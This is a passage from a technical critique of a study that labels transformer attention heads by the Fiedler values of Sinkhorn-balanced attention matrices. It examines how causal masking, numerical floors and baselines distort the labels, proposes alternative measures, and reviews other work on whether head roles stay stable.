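The convergence is slow because no finite row and column multipliers can turn a matrix with positive entries below the diagonal into the identity, so the multipliers keep growing or shrinking without end. Brualdi, Parter and Schneider (1966), in *The diagonal equivalence of a nonnegative matrix to a stochastic matrix*, prove that suitable multipliers exist if the matrix is "fully indecomposable". This condition excludes any matrix that can be rearranged into blocks with only zeros in the upper right, and a causal matrix already has that form.

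Longer prompts make convergence much slower. If every token gives some attention to the one before it, the entry just below the diagonal in column j eventually shrinks to about

j(n − j) / (2t)

after t rounds. For two tokens this is 1/(2t), as in the table. For 450 tokens, the largest of these entries would need about 2.5 million rounds to fall to 0.01.

If the code ignores self-attention, as SciPy's `laplacian` function does, it discards the large diagonal and scales up the small entries that remain below it before the limit. With two tokens, this leaves one link, and the Fiedler value is 2 however weak that link is. In longer prompts, links between neighbouring tokens fade most slowly, so the graph comes to look like a chain. For n tokens, its Fiedler value is about 9/n², or 0.02 for 23 tokens and 0.00005 for 450. All the study's prompts are long enough for such a chain to count as clustering,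 so the label doesn't depend on how the code treats the diagonal.

### What the floor in the code changes

The proof assumes exact zeros above the diagonal, but the code raises every entry to at least 10⁻¹², so each masked entry has a tiny positive weight. As Brualdi and colleagues recount, Sinkhorn had already proved that a strictly positive matrix can be scaled to be doubly stochastic, with multipliers that are unique apart from a common factor. The code's limit therefore differs slightly from the identity, and on long prompts it differs greatly.

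Take a head that attends uniformly to all the tokens the mask allows. Suppose, for simplicity, that the floor is the same fraction δ of the permitted weights in every row. The balanced matrix then has an exact formula:

Pᵢⱼ = θ^((i − j) mod n) · (1 − θ)/(1 − δ), with θ = δ^(1/n)

The exponent is the distance from token i back to token j on a ring, where the last token comes just before the first. With δ = 10⁻¹² and two tokens, θ is 10⁻⁶ and the matrix is nearly the identity. With 450 tokens, θ is 0.94, so each token gives about 6% of its attention to itself and attends 16 tokens back on average.

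For tokens near the start, 16 places back falls before the beginning of the prompt. After balancing, the first token gives about 5.6% of its attention to the *last* token, which the mask blocks. Balancing has multiplied that entry's arbitrary starting value of 10⁻¹² by more than ten billion.

The Fiedler value of this head depends on the floor as well:

| Floor, as a fraction of permitted weights | Fiedler value at 450 tokens |
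|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.17 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.048 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.027 |

A bidirectional head with uniform attention has a value of 1. A causal head with uniform attention counts as a clustering head at all three settings, even though it mixes tokens as much as the mask allows. In a real uniform head, the weights the mask allows get smaller with each row while the floor stays fixed, so these values would change somewhat.

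The stopping rule adds another numerical setting. The code stops when no entry changes by more than a given tolerance in a round, or when it reaches the maximum number of rounds. For two tokens and small x, each round changes x by about 2x². A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would stop the process after roughly 700 rounds, at x = 0.0007, long before it reached either the identity or the limit set by the floor. At 450 tokens, the floor speeds up convergence. Near the limit, the remaining error in the uniform head shrinks by about 5% per round, so around a hundred rounds would probably be enough.

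On long prompts, a causal head's value can retain some information about the head. For example, a head that attends only to the last ten tokens would have a lower value than one that attends uniformly. But the mask and the floor also affect these values, which all lie far below the first cutoff.

### Subtracting a baseline

*Part 1* includes code for two repairs but reports no separate results for either. One repair subtracts B, the Fiedler value of uniform causal attention at the same prompt length, from each head's Fiedler value F. For GPT-2, the classifier then uses the deviation F − B instead of F.

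The problem is that it keeps the old cutoffs. A head that behaves exactly like the baseline has a deviation of 0, which is below 0.3, so it gets the clustering label. So does a head that is more separated than the baseline, since its deviation is negative. With a baseline of 0.05, the labels come out as follows:

| Fiedler value F | Deviation F − B | Label from F | Label from the deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
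| 0.01 | −0.04 | clustering | clustering |
| 0.05 | 0.00 | clustering | clustering |
| 0.32 | 0.27 | mixed | clustering |
| 0.72 | 0.67 | mixing | mixed |

Subtracting a positive baseline raises the effective cutoffs to 0.35 and 0.75, so it can only move heads towards the clustering label. A sensible rule would at least treat a deviation of 0 as neutral and use separate cutoffs above and below 0. Even then, no head in this example could fall more than 0.05 below the baseline, so separation would be hard to detect.

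Dividing by the baseline would put a uniform causal head at 1, as in a bidirectional model. But it can't restore information that balancing has removed. In the two-token example, the uniform baseline is the head with x = 0.5. After 100 rounds, the head that started at 0.9 has a ratio of about 1.004 to this baseline, so the two are practically indistinguishable.

The code also computes the baseline with `sinkhorn_normalize` and the heads with `sinkhorn_normalize_batched`. If the two functions have different tolerances or limits on rounds, part of the deviation comes from those settings.

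Baseline subtraction may also explain the reported value of 0.000. If the code runs close to convergence, a nearly uniform causal head should have a raw value of around 0.05 on the longer prompts, which is hard to reconcile with 0.000. But its deviation would be about 0, and the printed classifier uses deviations for GPT-2. Untrained heads probably do attend almost uniformly, given the value of 0.97 in untrained ALBERT. *Part 1* doesn't specify which quantity it reports. If it reports the deviation, the untrained control's 0.000 came from comparing near-uniform attention with uniform attention, and its clustering label came from the misplaced cutoff.

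### Masking BERT

The other repair applies an artificial causal mask to BERT to test whether masking alone turns its heads into clustering heads. The code sets every entry above the diagonal of the attention matrix to zero, rescales the rows to sum to 1, and then balances the matrix and computes the Fiedler value as usual.

The proof already predicts the test's result for exact balancing. With the floor, the uniform head illustrates the size of the effect, as its value falls from 1 to about 0.05 on a 450-token prompt. Running the test would confirm that the mask distorts the labels in practice, but it would not recover the roles of GPT-2's heads.

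The test could still be more useful for checking whether masked values preserve the order of the heads. Each BERT head would have a value with the mask and one without it, so the heads could be ranked both ways. If the two rankings largely agreed across heads and prompts, GPT-2's raw values might be usable for ranking its heads, even though its labels are not. If they disagreed, there would be little reason to interpret differences among GPT-2's values.

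Even this comparison would favour heads that mostly attend to earlier tokens, because they keep most of their attention under the mask. A head that gives 90% of its attention to the next token loses that 90%, and rescaling inflates whatever is left. GPT-2's heads were trained with the mask in place, so a masked BERT head is only a rough substitute for a GPT-2 head.

### The follow-up post on GPT-2

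The author's follow-up post plots Fiedler values for GPT-2 and seems to contradict the labels. The random network's value is relatively high and hardly changes with depth, while the trained network's value drops early and then rises steadily. The post concludes that random weights allow general attention and that training cuts connections between tokens. The plot would show no gap between the two networks if both had raw values of 0.000, as *Part 1* can be read to claim.

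The two results are compatible if 0.000 is a deviation from the baseline. For example, the random model could have a raw value of 0.05 and the trained model 0.02. The random model's value would look relatively high on a plot with a narrow vertical scale, but with the cutoff at 0.3, every head in both models would be labelled clustering. The follow-up's text gives no numbers for the GPT-2 curves, so we can't tell from "relatively high" which label the random heads would get.

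The random models may also differ. The follow-up's random weights have the same norms as the trained ones. *Part 1* doesn't mention matching norms, and it describes the layers of untrained GPT-2 Large as distinct orthogonal maps, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. The size of the query and key weights affects how selective attention is, so two random versions of GPT-2 can have quite different attention matrices. Without the raw values for both versions, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the initialisation and how much from reporting different quantities.

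Comparing trained and random GPT-2 under the same mask is still better than applying fixed labels. Both models have the same mask, so it can't by itself produce a gap between them. If the gap is real, training has changed something about the attention. But the follow-up's explanation goes too far in two ways.

It describes random attention as a state in which any token can attend to any other, which is impossible in GPT-2 with or without training. It also claims that the weights learn which tokens should *not* attend to each other, rather than which ones should. Each row of the attention matrix sums to 1, so a head that takes attention away from one token must give it to others. A change in the Fiedler value can't distinguish these two effects.

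A lower value doesn't necessarily mean that trained GPT-2 keeps groups of tokens apart either, because local attention would also lower it. About half of the non-sink attention in Mistral-7B, another causal model, is local. If GPT-2's early layers attend mostly to nearby tokens, that alone could explain why the curve starts low.

Tokens in GPT-2 may still form clusters. *Clustering in causal attention masking* proves that tokens cluster in a simplified transformer with causal attention. In its simulations, the tokens usually form several clusters that last a very long time instead of quickly merging into one. Analyzing the causal model required different mathematical techniques from the bidirectional one, and measuring how causal heads route information also requires different tools.

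### Measures that respect the mask

An alternative is to keep the direction of attention and skip the balancing step, but standard measures for directed graphs work poorly on a causal matrix. Its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, so they reflect how much attention each token gives to itself but not where the rest goes.

Random walks have a related problem. If a walker moves from token to token with probabilities given by the attention weights, the causal mask lets it only stay put or move backwards, so it eventually reaches the first token and remains there. The usual Laplacian for directed graphs weights each token by how often the walker visits it in the long run, so here only the first token gets any weight. The walker could occasionally jump to a random token, as in Google's PageRank for web pages, but the result would depend on how often it jumps.

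A simpler measure compares how much attention leaks between groups with how much would leak if every token attended uniformly to the tokens it can see:

R = (attention given to other groups, summed over tokens) / (the same sum under uniform causal attention)

R is 0 if the groups are completely separate and 1 if attention is uniform. For equal groups without a mask, the Fiedler value has the same interpretation.

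With a causal mask, the matrix for "red blue seven nine" becomes:

| | red | blue | seven | nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **blue** | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| **seven** | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.846 | 0 |
| **nine** | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The colours can't attend to the numbers. "Seven" gives 0.154 of its attention to the colours and "nine" gives 0.10, for a total of 0.254. Under uniform causal attention they would give two thirds and one half, for a total of 1.167. R is therefore 0.22, close to the Fiedler value of 0.20 for the unmasked head. Exact Sinkhorn normalisation would reduce this head's value to 0.

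R requires a choice of groups. The HDBSCAN clusters at the same layer would be a natural choice, because R would then directly test whether the head's attention follows the token clusters. If no groups are available, one can build an undirected graph with the weights

wᵢⱼ = i · Aᵢⱼ for each earlier token j

and compute its Fiedler value without balancing. Token i can see i tokens including itself, so under uniform causal attention every link has a weight of 1, and the Fiedler value is n/(n − 1). For four tokens that is 1.33, while the example has a value of 0.58. The disadvantage is that small weights in late rows get multiplied by large numbers, so a few stray links can have too much influence.

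To judge whether either measure is unusually low, we compare the real head with shuffled versions of it. For each token, we keep its attention to itself and randomly reassign its other weights among the earlier tokens. This preserves the mask, the row sums and the entropy of every row, but destroys any pattern in *which* earlier tokens receive the attention. We repeat the shuffle several hundred times and see where the real head's value falls among the shuffled values. We must compute the measure from the unbalanced matrix, since exact balancing would reduce both the real and the shuffled heads to the identity.

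Four tokens are too few for this test. In the example, shuffling can change the leakage only through the row for "nine", whose weights of 0.03, 0.07 and 0.45 can go to the three earlier tokens in any order. The largest weight goes to "seven" in a third of the shuffles, and the leakage is then the same as in the real head. A prompt of several hundred tokens has far more arrangements, so shuffling would rarely reproduce the leakage of a head with a strong pattern.

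Complete shuffling also destroys locality, so a previous-token head could seem to separate groups unusually well just because neighbouring tokens often share a group. A stricter reference replaces each weight with the head's average weight for tokens that distance apart, then rescales the rows. If the real head puts much less attention between groups than this reference does, distance alone can't explain the separation. Repeating the comparison on many passages of the same length would show whether a GPT-2 head separates groups consistently.

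## When a stable role comes from the weights

The causal mask gives GPT-2's heads a stable label with or without training, so a constant label is not enough to trace a role to the trained weights. BERT and ALBERT have no such mask, which makes the inference more plausible for them. *Part 1* draws it in one step, but written out in full it runs:

1. The head gets the same label on every prompt.
2. The prompts differ in content.
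3. Therefore, content does not determine the label.
4. Therefore, the trained weights do.

A head's label depends on the architecture, the weights and the prompt, but running one trained model on several texts varies only the prompt. If the label stays the same, we learn that these changes of prompt don't affect it, but not whether a change of weights would.

### Gaps in the argument

Prompts that differ in many ways can still share the feature that gives a head its role. For example, a BERT head that mostly attends to separators may keep its role only because every prompt contains a separator. Running the same texts without separators would test this.

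Even if the label is constant, content may still determine the routing, because the label depends on how easily the attention graph splits and not on which tokens end up together. If the attention of the invented head for "red blue seven nine" depends only on the words, "blue" gives 0.30 to "red" wherever the two stand. The third token then gives 0.30 to the first on "red seven blue nine", compared with 0.05 on the original prompt. The Fiedler value is 0.20 on both, because reordering a graph's nodes doesn't change its eigenvalues. If the head's attention depended only on position instead, its matrix would be the same on both prompts, and the value would again be 0.20. The head would count as a stable clustering head in either case, although the words affect its routing only in the first.

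The last step wrongly assumes that if content doesn't determine the label, the trained weights must. The causal mask is one counterexample, and untrained ALBERT is another. *Part 1* reports that untrained ALBERT's first plateau of token clustering begins near layer 4 on every prompt. Under the study's rule, an onset this consistent counts as "weight-level" even though the weights are random, so "weight-level" can't mean "learned".

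### Three causes and how to separate them

A label can be constant for three reasons. An architectural cause would produce it with almost any weights. A learned cause requires trained weights but works on a wide range of texts. A content-driven cause depends on something in the text, and the label stays constant only because every tested prompt has it. Each pair of causes calls for a different comparison:

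| Causes to separate | Keep the same | Change | How to interpret the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architectural and learned | architecture, prompts, layers | trained weights to random ones | if the label survives, it doesn't require training |
| Learned and content-driven | trained weights, prompt length | the text, including texts without the suspected feature | if the label changes, content matters |
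| Architectural and content-driven | random weights, prompt length | the text, including random strings of tokens | if the label changes, content matters even without training |

The study's row of full stops shows how content can affect a head's Fiedler value without training. Every token starts with the same word vector, so the tokens differ only in position. If a bidirectional head's scores don't depend on position, all its attention weights are equal and its Fiedler value is 1, whatever its Q and K are.

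A variable label need not come from content either, since prompt length alone can change the label of a local head.

### What the untrained twin shows

*Part 1* concludes that ALBERT's clustering heads are learned, because an untrained version of the model has only mixing heads. Both versions have the same architecture and were given the same prompts, so the comparison is good evidence that the architecture alone doesn't make heads cluster, and that the trained weights are at least part of the reason some do.

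The comparison with untrained ALBERT is weaker evidence about individual heads, because the untrained model collapses so early that its averages cover only two or three layers. Suppose a trained head has a value of 0.90 at the first two layers and 0.15 at the next ten. Its mean over all 12 layers is 0.275, which makes it a clustering head, but over the first two layers alone it would be a mixing head like those in the untrained model. A fair comparison would use the same early layers in both models.

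Even then, we wouldn't know how the random heads would treat tokens that had not merged. To find out, one could feed the trained model's token vectors into the random heads and the random model's vectors into the trained heads. Together with the unswapped pairings, this gives four combinations per layer. If the trained heads separate the trained vectors and the random heads don't, the separation depends on the trained heads' own Q and K. If both separate them, training has arranged the tokens so that even an arbitrary head keeps them apart, and calling this the role of a particular head would be misleading.

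The size of the weights matters too. Take two equal groups, and let each token score the members of its own group higher by g. The leakage is then 1/(1 + exp(g)), so

λ₂ = 2 / (1 + exp(g))

A gap of 0.06 gives a value of 0.97, the figure for untrained ALBERT. Multiplying Q by 50 raises the gap to 3 and lowers the value to 0.09. The head still prefers the same tokens, but its label changes from mixing to clustering. Training could therefore produce clustering heads partly by enlarging Q and K. But in *transformers resist their own architecture*, trained ALBERT's values stay well below those of the size-matched random twin, so size is probably not the whole explanation.

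*Part 1* seems to use only one set of random weights. If that one network has no clustering heads, up to 95% of random networks could still have some, at 95% confidence. Ten networks without any would lower this limit to 26%. A value of 0.97 is so far above the cutoff of 0.3 that one network is more informative than this calculation suggests, but testing more random networks would take little compute because they need no training.

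The post also argues that clustering heads make tokens collapse into several lasting clusters instead of a single group, but don't cause the collapse itself. Tokens in untrained ALBERT collapse without clustering heads, which supports the claim that these heads aren't necessary for collapse. But trained and untrained ALBERT also differ in their value matrices and feed-forward parts, and elsewhere the post argues that repulsion from the value matrix keeps the clusters apart. One could test the heads' contribution by making the clustering heads of trained ALBERT attend uniformly, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the clusters merge sooner.

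### A fixed rule with a changing label

Induction heads show that it is also unsafe to infer a content-driven role from a label that varies across prompts. When the current token has occurred earlier in the text, an induction head attends to the token that followed it there. For example, if "Charlotte Brontë" appears in a text and "Charlotte" appears again later, the head attends from the second "Charlotte" to "Brontë", which helps the model predict the next word.

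Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, score these heads in GPT-2 small with a test from Olsson and colleagues (2022). The input is a string of random tokens followed by an exact copy. The score is the average attention that a token in the copy gives to the token after its first occurrence. Head 5 in layer 5, head 9 in layer 6 and head 10 in layer 7 score 0.93, 0.92 and 0.90. Random strings contain no familiar phrases, so these heads can't rely on memorised word pairs, and their weights must implement a general rule.

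GPT-2's Fiedler labels are unusable, so this example uses a head with the same rule in a model without a mask. If the current token appeared earlier in the prompt, the head gives 90% of its attention to the token that followed that earlier occurrence and spreads the other 10% evenly over the prompt. Otherwise, it spreads all its attention evenly. On a long prompt with no repeated tokens, its attention is uniform and its Fiedler value is 1, so it is a mixing head.

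Now let the second half of the prompt repeat the first half word for word. (For simplicity, the last token attends to the first.) The first half then receives far more attention than the second, and balancing reduces each strong link from 90% to 77%. Averaging with the transpose then leaves about 0.385 on each link. The smallest ratio in the definition of λ₂ comes from numbers that are equal for linked tokens and sum to 0 within each half. The evenly spread attention cancels out, so Wx = 0.385x and

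λ₂ = 1 − 0.385 ≈ 0.61

This is a mixed head. Under the stability rule, its role would be content-driven because its label changes between the two prompts, even though it performs the same function on both. Where the head attends depends on the text, but its weights determine how it uses that text. A better way to check whether such a function is stable is to test it directly, for example by comparing the induction score across many different random strings.

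### Replacing attention with a constant matrix

A more direct test removes the prompt's influence on attention and measures how much the model's performance drops. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) ran this test on three bidirectional models, BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. For each task, they averaged each head's attention matrix, entry by entry, over the training texts and used the result as the head's attention on every input. Tokens still exchanged information, but each position gave fixed shares of its attention to the other positions. They then froze the models and trained a small classifier on the token vectors for each of six English tasks.

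Replacing every head lowered performance by 8% on average. Replacing half of them, chosen by a procedure that estimates how little each head depends on its input, rarely caused a major drop. Matrices built from a different dataset worked about as well. About 90% of the matrices concentrated attention on the token itself or its neighbours, and about 40% put most of it on special tokens, sometimes combined with the local pattern.

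The 8% figure needs a baseline because the classifier can solve much of these tasks from the individual words. Hassid and colleagues also tested RoBERTa base with all heads switched off. The table's last column, calculated from the rounded scores, shows how much of the gap between no attention and normal attention the constant matrices recover.

| Task | Heads off | Constant attention | Normal attention | Share of gap recovered |
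|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 58% |
| Detecting paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 40% |
| Classifying sentiment | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 64% |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 25% |
| Finding names | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 91% |
| Tagging parts of speech | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 100% |

Fixed patterns are almost enough for finding names and tagging parts of speech, tasks that often depend on neighbouring words. They recover much less performance when the model has to relate two sentences. On the grammar task, the score falls from 0.47 to 0.31, a relative drop of 34%, although the paper says the largest drop is no more than 20%.

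The replacement reduced performance more on predicting masked words, the task these models were trained on, than on the six classifier tasks. Hassid and colleagues suspect that the models are less adaptable on their training task. As evidence, they point to ELECTRA, which had a different training objective and lost less on masked words, but was also much worse at predicting them to begin with. Better models also lost more from the replacement, so these results from 2022-era models may not apply to today's stronger ones.

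A head's attention may vary in ways that don't affect the task, so a small drop in performance after replacing it doesn't show that the attention is constant. The experiment also made attention more regular than usual by fixing the positions of the separators, which normally move with the length of the text.

A stable label also doesn't mean that a constant matrix would represent the head well. Suppose each token splits its attention evenly between itself and one partner, and the pairs are 1–2 and 3–4 on half of the prompts and 1–3 and 2–4 on the others. The Fiedler value is 0 on every prompt, so the label is always clustering. But in the average matrix, each token gives half of its attention to itself and a quarter to each of two others, which raises the textbook Fiedler value to 0.50.

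### Average attention between words

Adler and colleagues use a baseline that takes the words into account. For each head, they measure Āₛₜ, the average attention that a token of type s gives to type t when t is present. A type is an entry in the model's vocabulary, such as "October". For a new text, they take the averages for the types it contains and rescale them to sum to 1:

Âₛₜ = Āₛₜ / Σᵤ Āₛᵤ

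They combine these weights with each type's average value vector, which gives a predicted output ẑ for the head. The paper calls this prediction a mean field. The head's deviation from it is

D = 1 − cos(z, ẑ)

where z is the actual output. D is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

For example, suppose "blue" gives on average 0.30 of its attention to "red", 0.10 to "seven" and 0.50 to itself. For a text containing only these three words, the predicted shares are 0.33, 0.11 and 0.56. Let the value vectors be (1, 0) for the colours and (0, 1) for "seven", so the predicted output is (0.89, 0.11). If the head actually gives 0.80 to "seven" and 0.10 to each colour, its output is (0.20, 0.80) and D is 0.64.

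The prediction depends on which words are present but not on their order, so a low deviation doesn't make a head independent of content. It means that the head's output largely follows from a fixed table of preferences between words. The deviation can be high because the attention is unusual or because the words' value vectors differ from their averages in this context. The Fiedler value depends only on the attention, so only the routing part of the deviation bears on a clustering or mixing label. The paper separates the two parts for four kinds of prompt in GPT-2 and also measures how much the model's prediction loss rises when the mean field replaces its attention:

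| Prompts | Deviation | Part from routing | Part from value vectors | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens with a repeated passage | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 9.19 |
| Five examples of a task, then a question | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 9.90 |
| Ordinary web text | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 2.36 |
| Random tokens without the repetition | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.07 | −0.82 |

The replacement is most harmful where the answer depends on earlier parts of the prompt. The deviation is the same on ordinary text and unrepeated random tokens, but the replacement hurts performance only on ordinary text. The averages poorly represent the word combinations in random strings, so a high deviation can simply reflect an unusual prompt. It is best to report the change in loss alongside the deviation.

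Adler and colleagues also rank GPT-2 small's 144 heads, but with a different score. They average each head's output over many contexts before comparing it with the prediction, which cancels much of the variation between texts. The three induction heads come 9th, 15th and 17th. Several previous-token heads rank near the bottom, because their average behaviour depends only on which words tend to follow each other. Both kinds of head follow fixed rules but rank far apart, so the ranking can't separate weight-determined roles from content-driven ones. Five of the top seven heads mainly transmit information about position, so a high rank doesn't require sensitivity to meaning.

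Adler and colleagues' training experiment adds to the evidence from untrained controls. They replaced attention with the mean field at 19 stages in the training of Pythia, a family of GPT-style models, at sizes of 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. The replacement covered the 1,000 most frequent types, which account for 65% of the text. Up to about step 100, it barely changed the loss, even though training had already reduced the loss by more than three nats (units of prediction error). The difference in loss began to grow around step 128 and rose sharply towards steps 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads form.

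After allowing for how often each type occurs, a Pythia head's attention varied between types by a factor of only about 1.5 at initialisation and more than 20 by the end of training. This makes the near-uniform attention of untrained ALBERT less surprising, although Pythia is a causal model with a different architecture. Measuring throughout training could also be a better control than a single random twin. Fiedler values computed at many stages of a bidirectional model's training would show when clustering heads appear and whether they keep their labels afterwards.

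The two kinds of average could also help explain a head's Fiedler value. For each head in each layer of BERT, one could use one set of texts to estimate a constant matrix and a table of average attention between words. One could then take new texts of the same length and compute Fiedler values from the constant matrix, the word-based prediction and the actual attention. Suppose these were 0.80, 0.30 and 0.25. The constant matrix would wrongly classify the head as mixing, while the word-based prediction would be close to the true value, so most of the separation would come from the identity of the words. If the values were instead 0.27, 0.26 and 0.25, a fixed positional pattern would be enough to explain the separation. Matrices with similar Fiedler values can still group tokens differently, so one should also check that the predicted and actual matrices link the same tokens.

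### Classifying heads from their weights

Another approach is to classify heads without running the model on any prompt. Leaving out β, the score of token j for token i can be written as

⟨Qxᵢ, Kxⱼ⟩ = xᵢᵀ(QᵀK)xⱼ

so QᵀK describes how the head compares any two vectors. In ALBERT base, this matrix has 768 rows and columns, but each head works in only 64 dimensions, so at most 64 of its singular values are non-zero. They are cheap to compute. The singular value decompositions Q = U₁S₁V₁ᵀ and K = U₂S₂V₂ᵀ give

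QᵀK = V₁(S₁U₁ᵀU₂S₂)V₂ᵀ

The columns of V₁ and V₂ are perpendicular and have length 1, so the 64-by-64 matrix in brackets has the same non-zero singular values as QᵀK. One can square these values, divide the squares by their mean, and group heads whose distributions have similar shapes. A head with a few dominant values compares tokens along a few directions, while a head with a flat distribution uses many.

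Classes computed from the weights alone can't change with the prompt, so their stability isn't evidence that a head's routing is stable. In ALBERT, for example, a head has the same QᵀK at every pass, but its Fiedler value approaches 1 as the tokens merge.

Heads with identical singular values can also route information in opposite ways. For example, with two pairs of tokens at right angles to each other and β = 9, setting QᵀK to the identity matrix makes tokens attend almost only within their own pair, and the Fiedler value is about 0.0002. Setting it to minus the identity makes them attend almost only to the other pair, and the value is 1. All singular values are 1 in both cases, but the first head is clustering and the second is mixing. Dividing by the mean also discards the size of the weights, which can change the label by itself, as the factor of 50 did.

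The spectrum also leaves out the bias vectors in BERT and GPT-2. If a head adds a constant vector b to every query, b contributes ⟨b, Kxⱼ⟩ to the score of token j, whichever token is attending. This term can lead all tokens to attend to the same sink without changing QᵀK.

A weight-based classification is still useful if it predicts how heads behave on real text. For BERT, one could fit a model on half of the heads to predict their Fiedler values from their spectra, then test it on the other half with new passages. Comparing its predictions with those based on layer number alone would show whether the spectra contain information about routing that the layer number doesn't.

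## How stable head roles are in other studies

Several research groups have sorted attention heads by measures other than the Fiedler value, and some have tested in different ways whether the results hold. A head might keep its label across new samples of the same kind of text, a new prompt format, a new task or a new training run, and keeping it through one of these changes doesn't imply keeping it through another. *Part 1* labels heads on single prompts of different kinds. None of the studies below does quite that, so their figures can't directly confirm or refute its labels.

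### New samples of the same kind of text

Clark and colleagues mapped the heads of BERT base by how much their attention distributions diverge, and found that heads in the same layer tend to behave alike. The map compares heads with one another, so it doesn't show whether a head behaves the same way on new text.

Their results on grammar come closer to a test of stability. For each word in a set of annotated Wall Street Journal articles, they took the other word that a head attends to most, ignoring separators and the start token. The layer 8 head that links direct objects to their verbs picks the right verb 86.8% of the time. Always choosing the word at the best fixed distance is right 40.0% of the time. Another head in layer 8 finds the noun that belongs to a determiner such as "the" 94.3% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the best fixed distance. Both heads perform their functional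 roles fairly consistently across sentences from one newspaper.

In *How Far Does BERT Look At*, Guan, Leng and Li (2020) sorted the 384 heads of BERT large by attention distance. They described each head with 21 numbers: the attention from each token to itself, to four special tokens (the start token, separator, comma and full stop) and to 16 distance bands, each covering a sixteenth of the text's length. They averaged these numbers over 1,000 samples from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Then they grouped the heads with K-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each head to the nearest of several centres and moves the centres, until the groups stop changing.

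With four centres, the groups were easy to interpret. "Diagonal" heads attend to nearby tokens, "vertical" heads to special tokens, and "dense" heads spread their attention widely. The largest group, with 34.11% of the heads, mixes the dense and vertical patterns. The four published shares add up to 98.99%. The diagonal share of 25.56% is probably a misprint for 26.56%, which would make that group 102 heads and bring the total to 384 heads.

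To measure stability, Guan and colleagues fitted the clustering ten times on random halves of the data and checked how often the assignments agreed. Agreement was 95.98% for the pretrained model and between 94.37% and 96.26% for three versions fine-tuned on different tasks. The paper doesn't make clear whether they halved the texts or the heads. None of the percentages corresponds to a whole number of heads out of 384, so they may be averages over several comparisons.

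Either way, this test is much easier to pass than one that requires a head to get the same label on every prompt. If the halves contain different heads, each head's 21 averages stay fixed and only the boundaries between groups can move. If the halves contain different texts, each average still covers 500 samples. For example, a head might give 70% of its attention to special tokens on half of the texts and 10% on the other half. Its average is 40%, and in a random 500 of the 1,000 texts it will nearly always be between 38% and 42%. The head would very likely be put in the same group every time, even though it doesn't give 40% of its attention to special tokens on any text.

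The width of the distance bands also depends on the length of the text. In a sample of 320 tokens, each band is 20 tokens wide, so a head that attends to the ten nearest tokens on each side stays within the first band. In a sample of 80 tokens, each band is five tokens wide, and the same head fills the first two. Averaging over samples of different lengths hides this difference, just as a single Fiedler label can hide how a local head's role depends on length.

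Guan and colleagues also tested what the groups contribute to answering SQuAD questions. They either switched off all the heads in a group or replaced their attention with uniform attention. The unmodified model was 82.85% accurate.

| Group | Accuracy with the group switched off | Accuracy with uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 79.92% | 74.68% |
| Diagonal | 4.59% | 1.27% |
| Dense and vertical | 73.33% | 9.13% |
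| Vertical | 81.42% | 53.17% |

The vertical heads are sink heads. Removing them worsens performance by 1.4 points, but making their attention uniform worsens it by almost 30. Oskin found the same effect in Mistral-7B. Because this model is bidirectional, the objection to treating a sink head as a uniform mixing head no longer relies on an analogy.

In a newer study, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used entirely new inputs instead of splitting one set in half. They labelled all 1,088 heads in five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Every prompt had the same layout: five random words, a target word, ten distractors, and the same five words again. The model had to predict the target.

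Their labels depend only on attention from the final position, averaged over many prompts. A head is a previous-token head if it gives more than 0.20 of that attention to the preceding token, a sink head if it gives more than 0.30 to the start token, and an induction head if it gives more than 0.15 to the earlier occurrence of the current token. After each score is divided by its threshold, the highest must also be at least 1.5 times the second highest. Most of the remaining heads count as diffuse.

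Each draw used a new sample of words, and 77% to 87% of heads kept the same label across draws. The task, the prompt length and the position of every repeated word stayed the same, so this is stability across samples of one very regular kind of text. Even with this much held fixed, 13% to 23% of labels changed.

The choice of thresholds mattered about as much. Halving or doubling them changed 7% to 35% of the labels. The standard definition of an induction head requires attention to the token *after* the earlier occurrence, which in this task is the answer. Switching to that definition also changed 13.1% of the labels. Stability across prompts is therefore little evidence that another reasonable definition would give the same roles.

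Oskin checked a smaller set of heads in Mistral-7B, the "reader" heads, which attend to an earlier occurrence of the current word and help predict what follows. He chose the 16 best reader heads separately on two halves of a set of four novels. Thirteen heads were in both lists, all in layers 15 to 22. Two random choices of 16 heads would share 0.25 heads on average if drawn from the whole model, and one if drawn from only those eight layers. So reader heads are quite reproducible across novels. The result doesn't show whether the other 1,000 or so heads are as stable, or whether the reader heads would be the same on text other than fiction.

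### A new prompt format

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) changed the order of the information in a prompt. Their prompts state facts such as "A is True", define a logical expression and ask for its value. The facts come before the expression in one version and after it in the other. The study covers Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Qwen3, with 20,000 pairs of prompts for each order.

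The paper describes three roles. Splitting heads attend to commas, which separate the parts of the prompt. Transmission heads move information within a part to that part's last token. Fact-retrieval heads attend from the question or the expression back to the words "True" and "False". In Qwen3-8B, splitting heads are concentrated in the early layers, transmission heads in the middle layers, and fact-retrieval heads in the middle to late layers.

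Switching the order preserved the broad organisation in all four models. Facts mattered most in earlier layers, expressions in later ones and the question last, although the stages moved by a few layers. This shows that the model's overall organisation is robust to the format, but individual heads could still swap roles. Counting the heads in each role under both orders would give only a minimum for how many heads changed roles. If each order had 100 splitting heads, they could be the same 100 or two entirely different sets.

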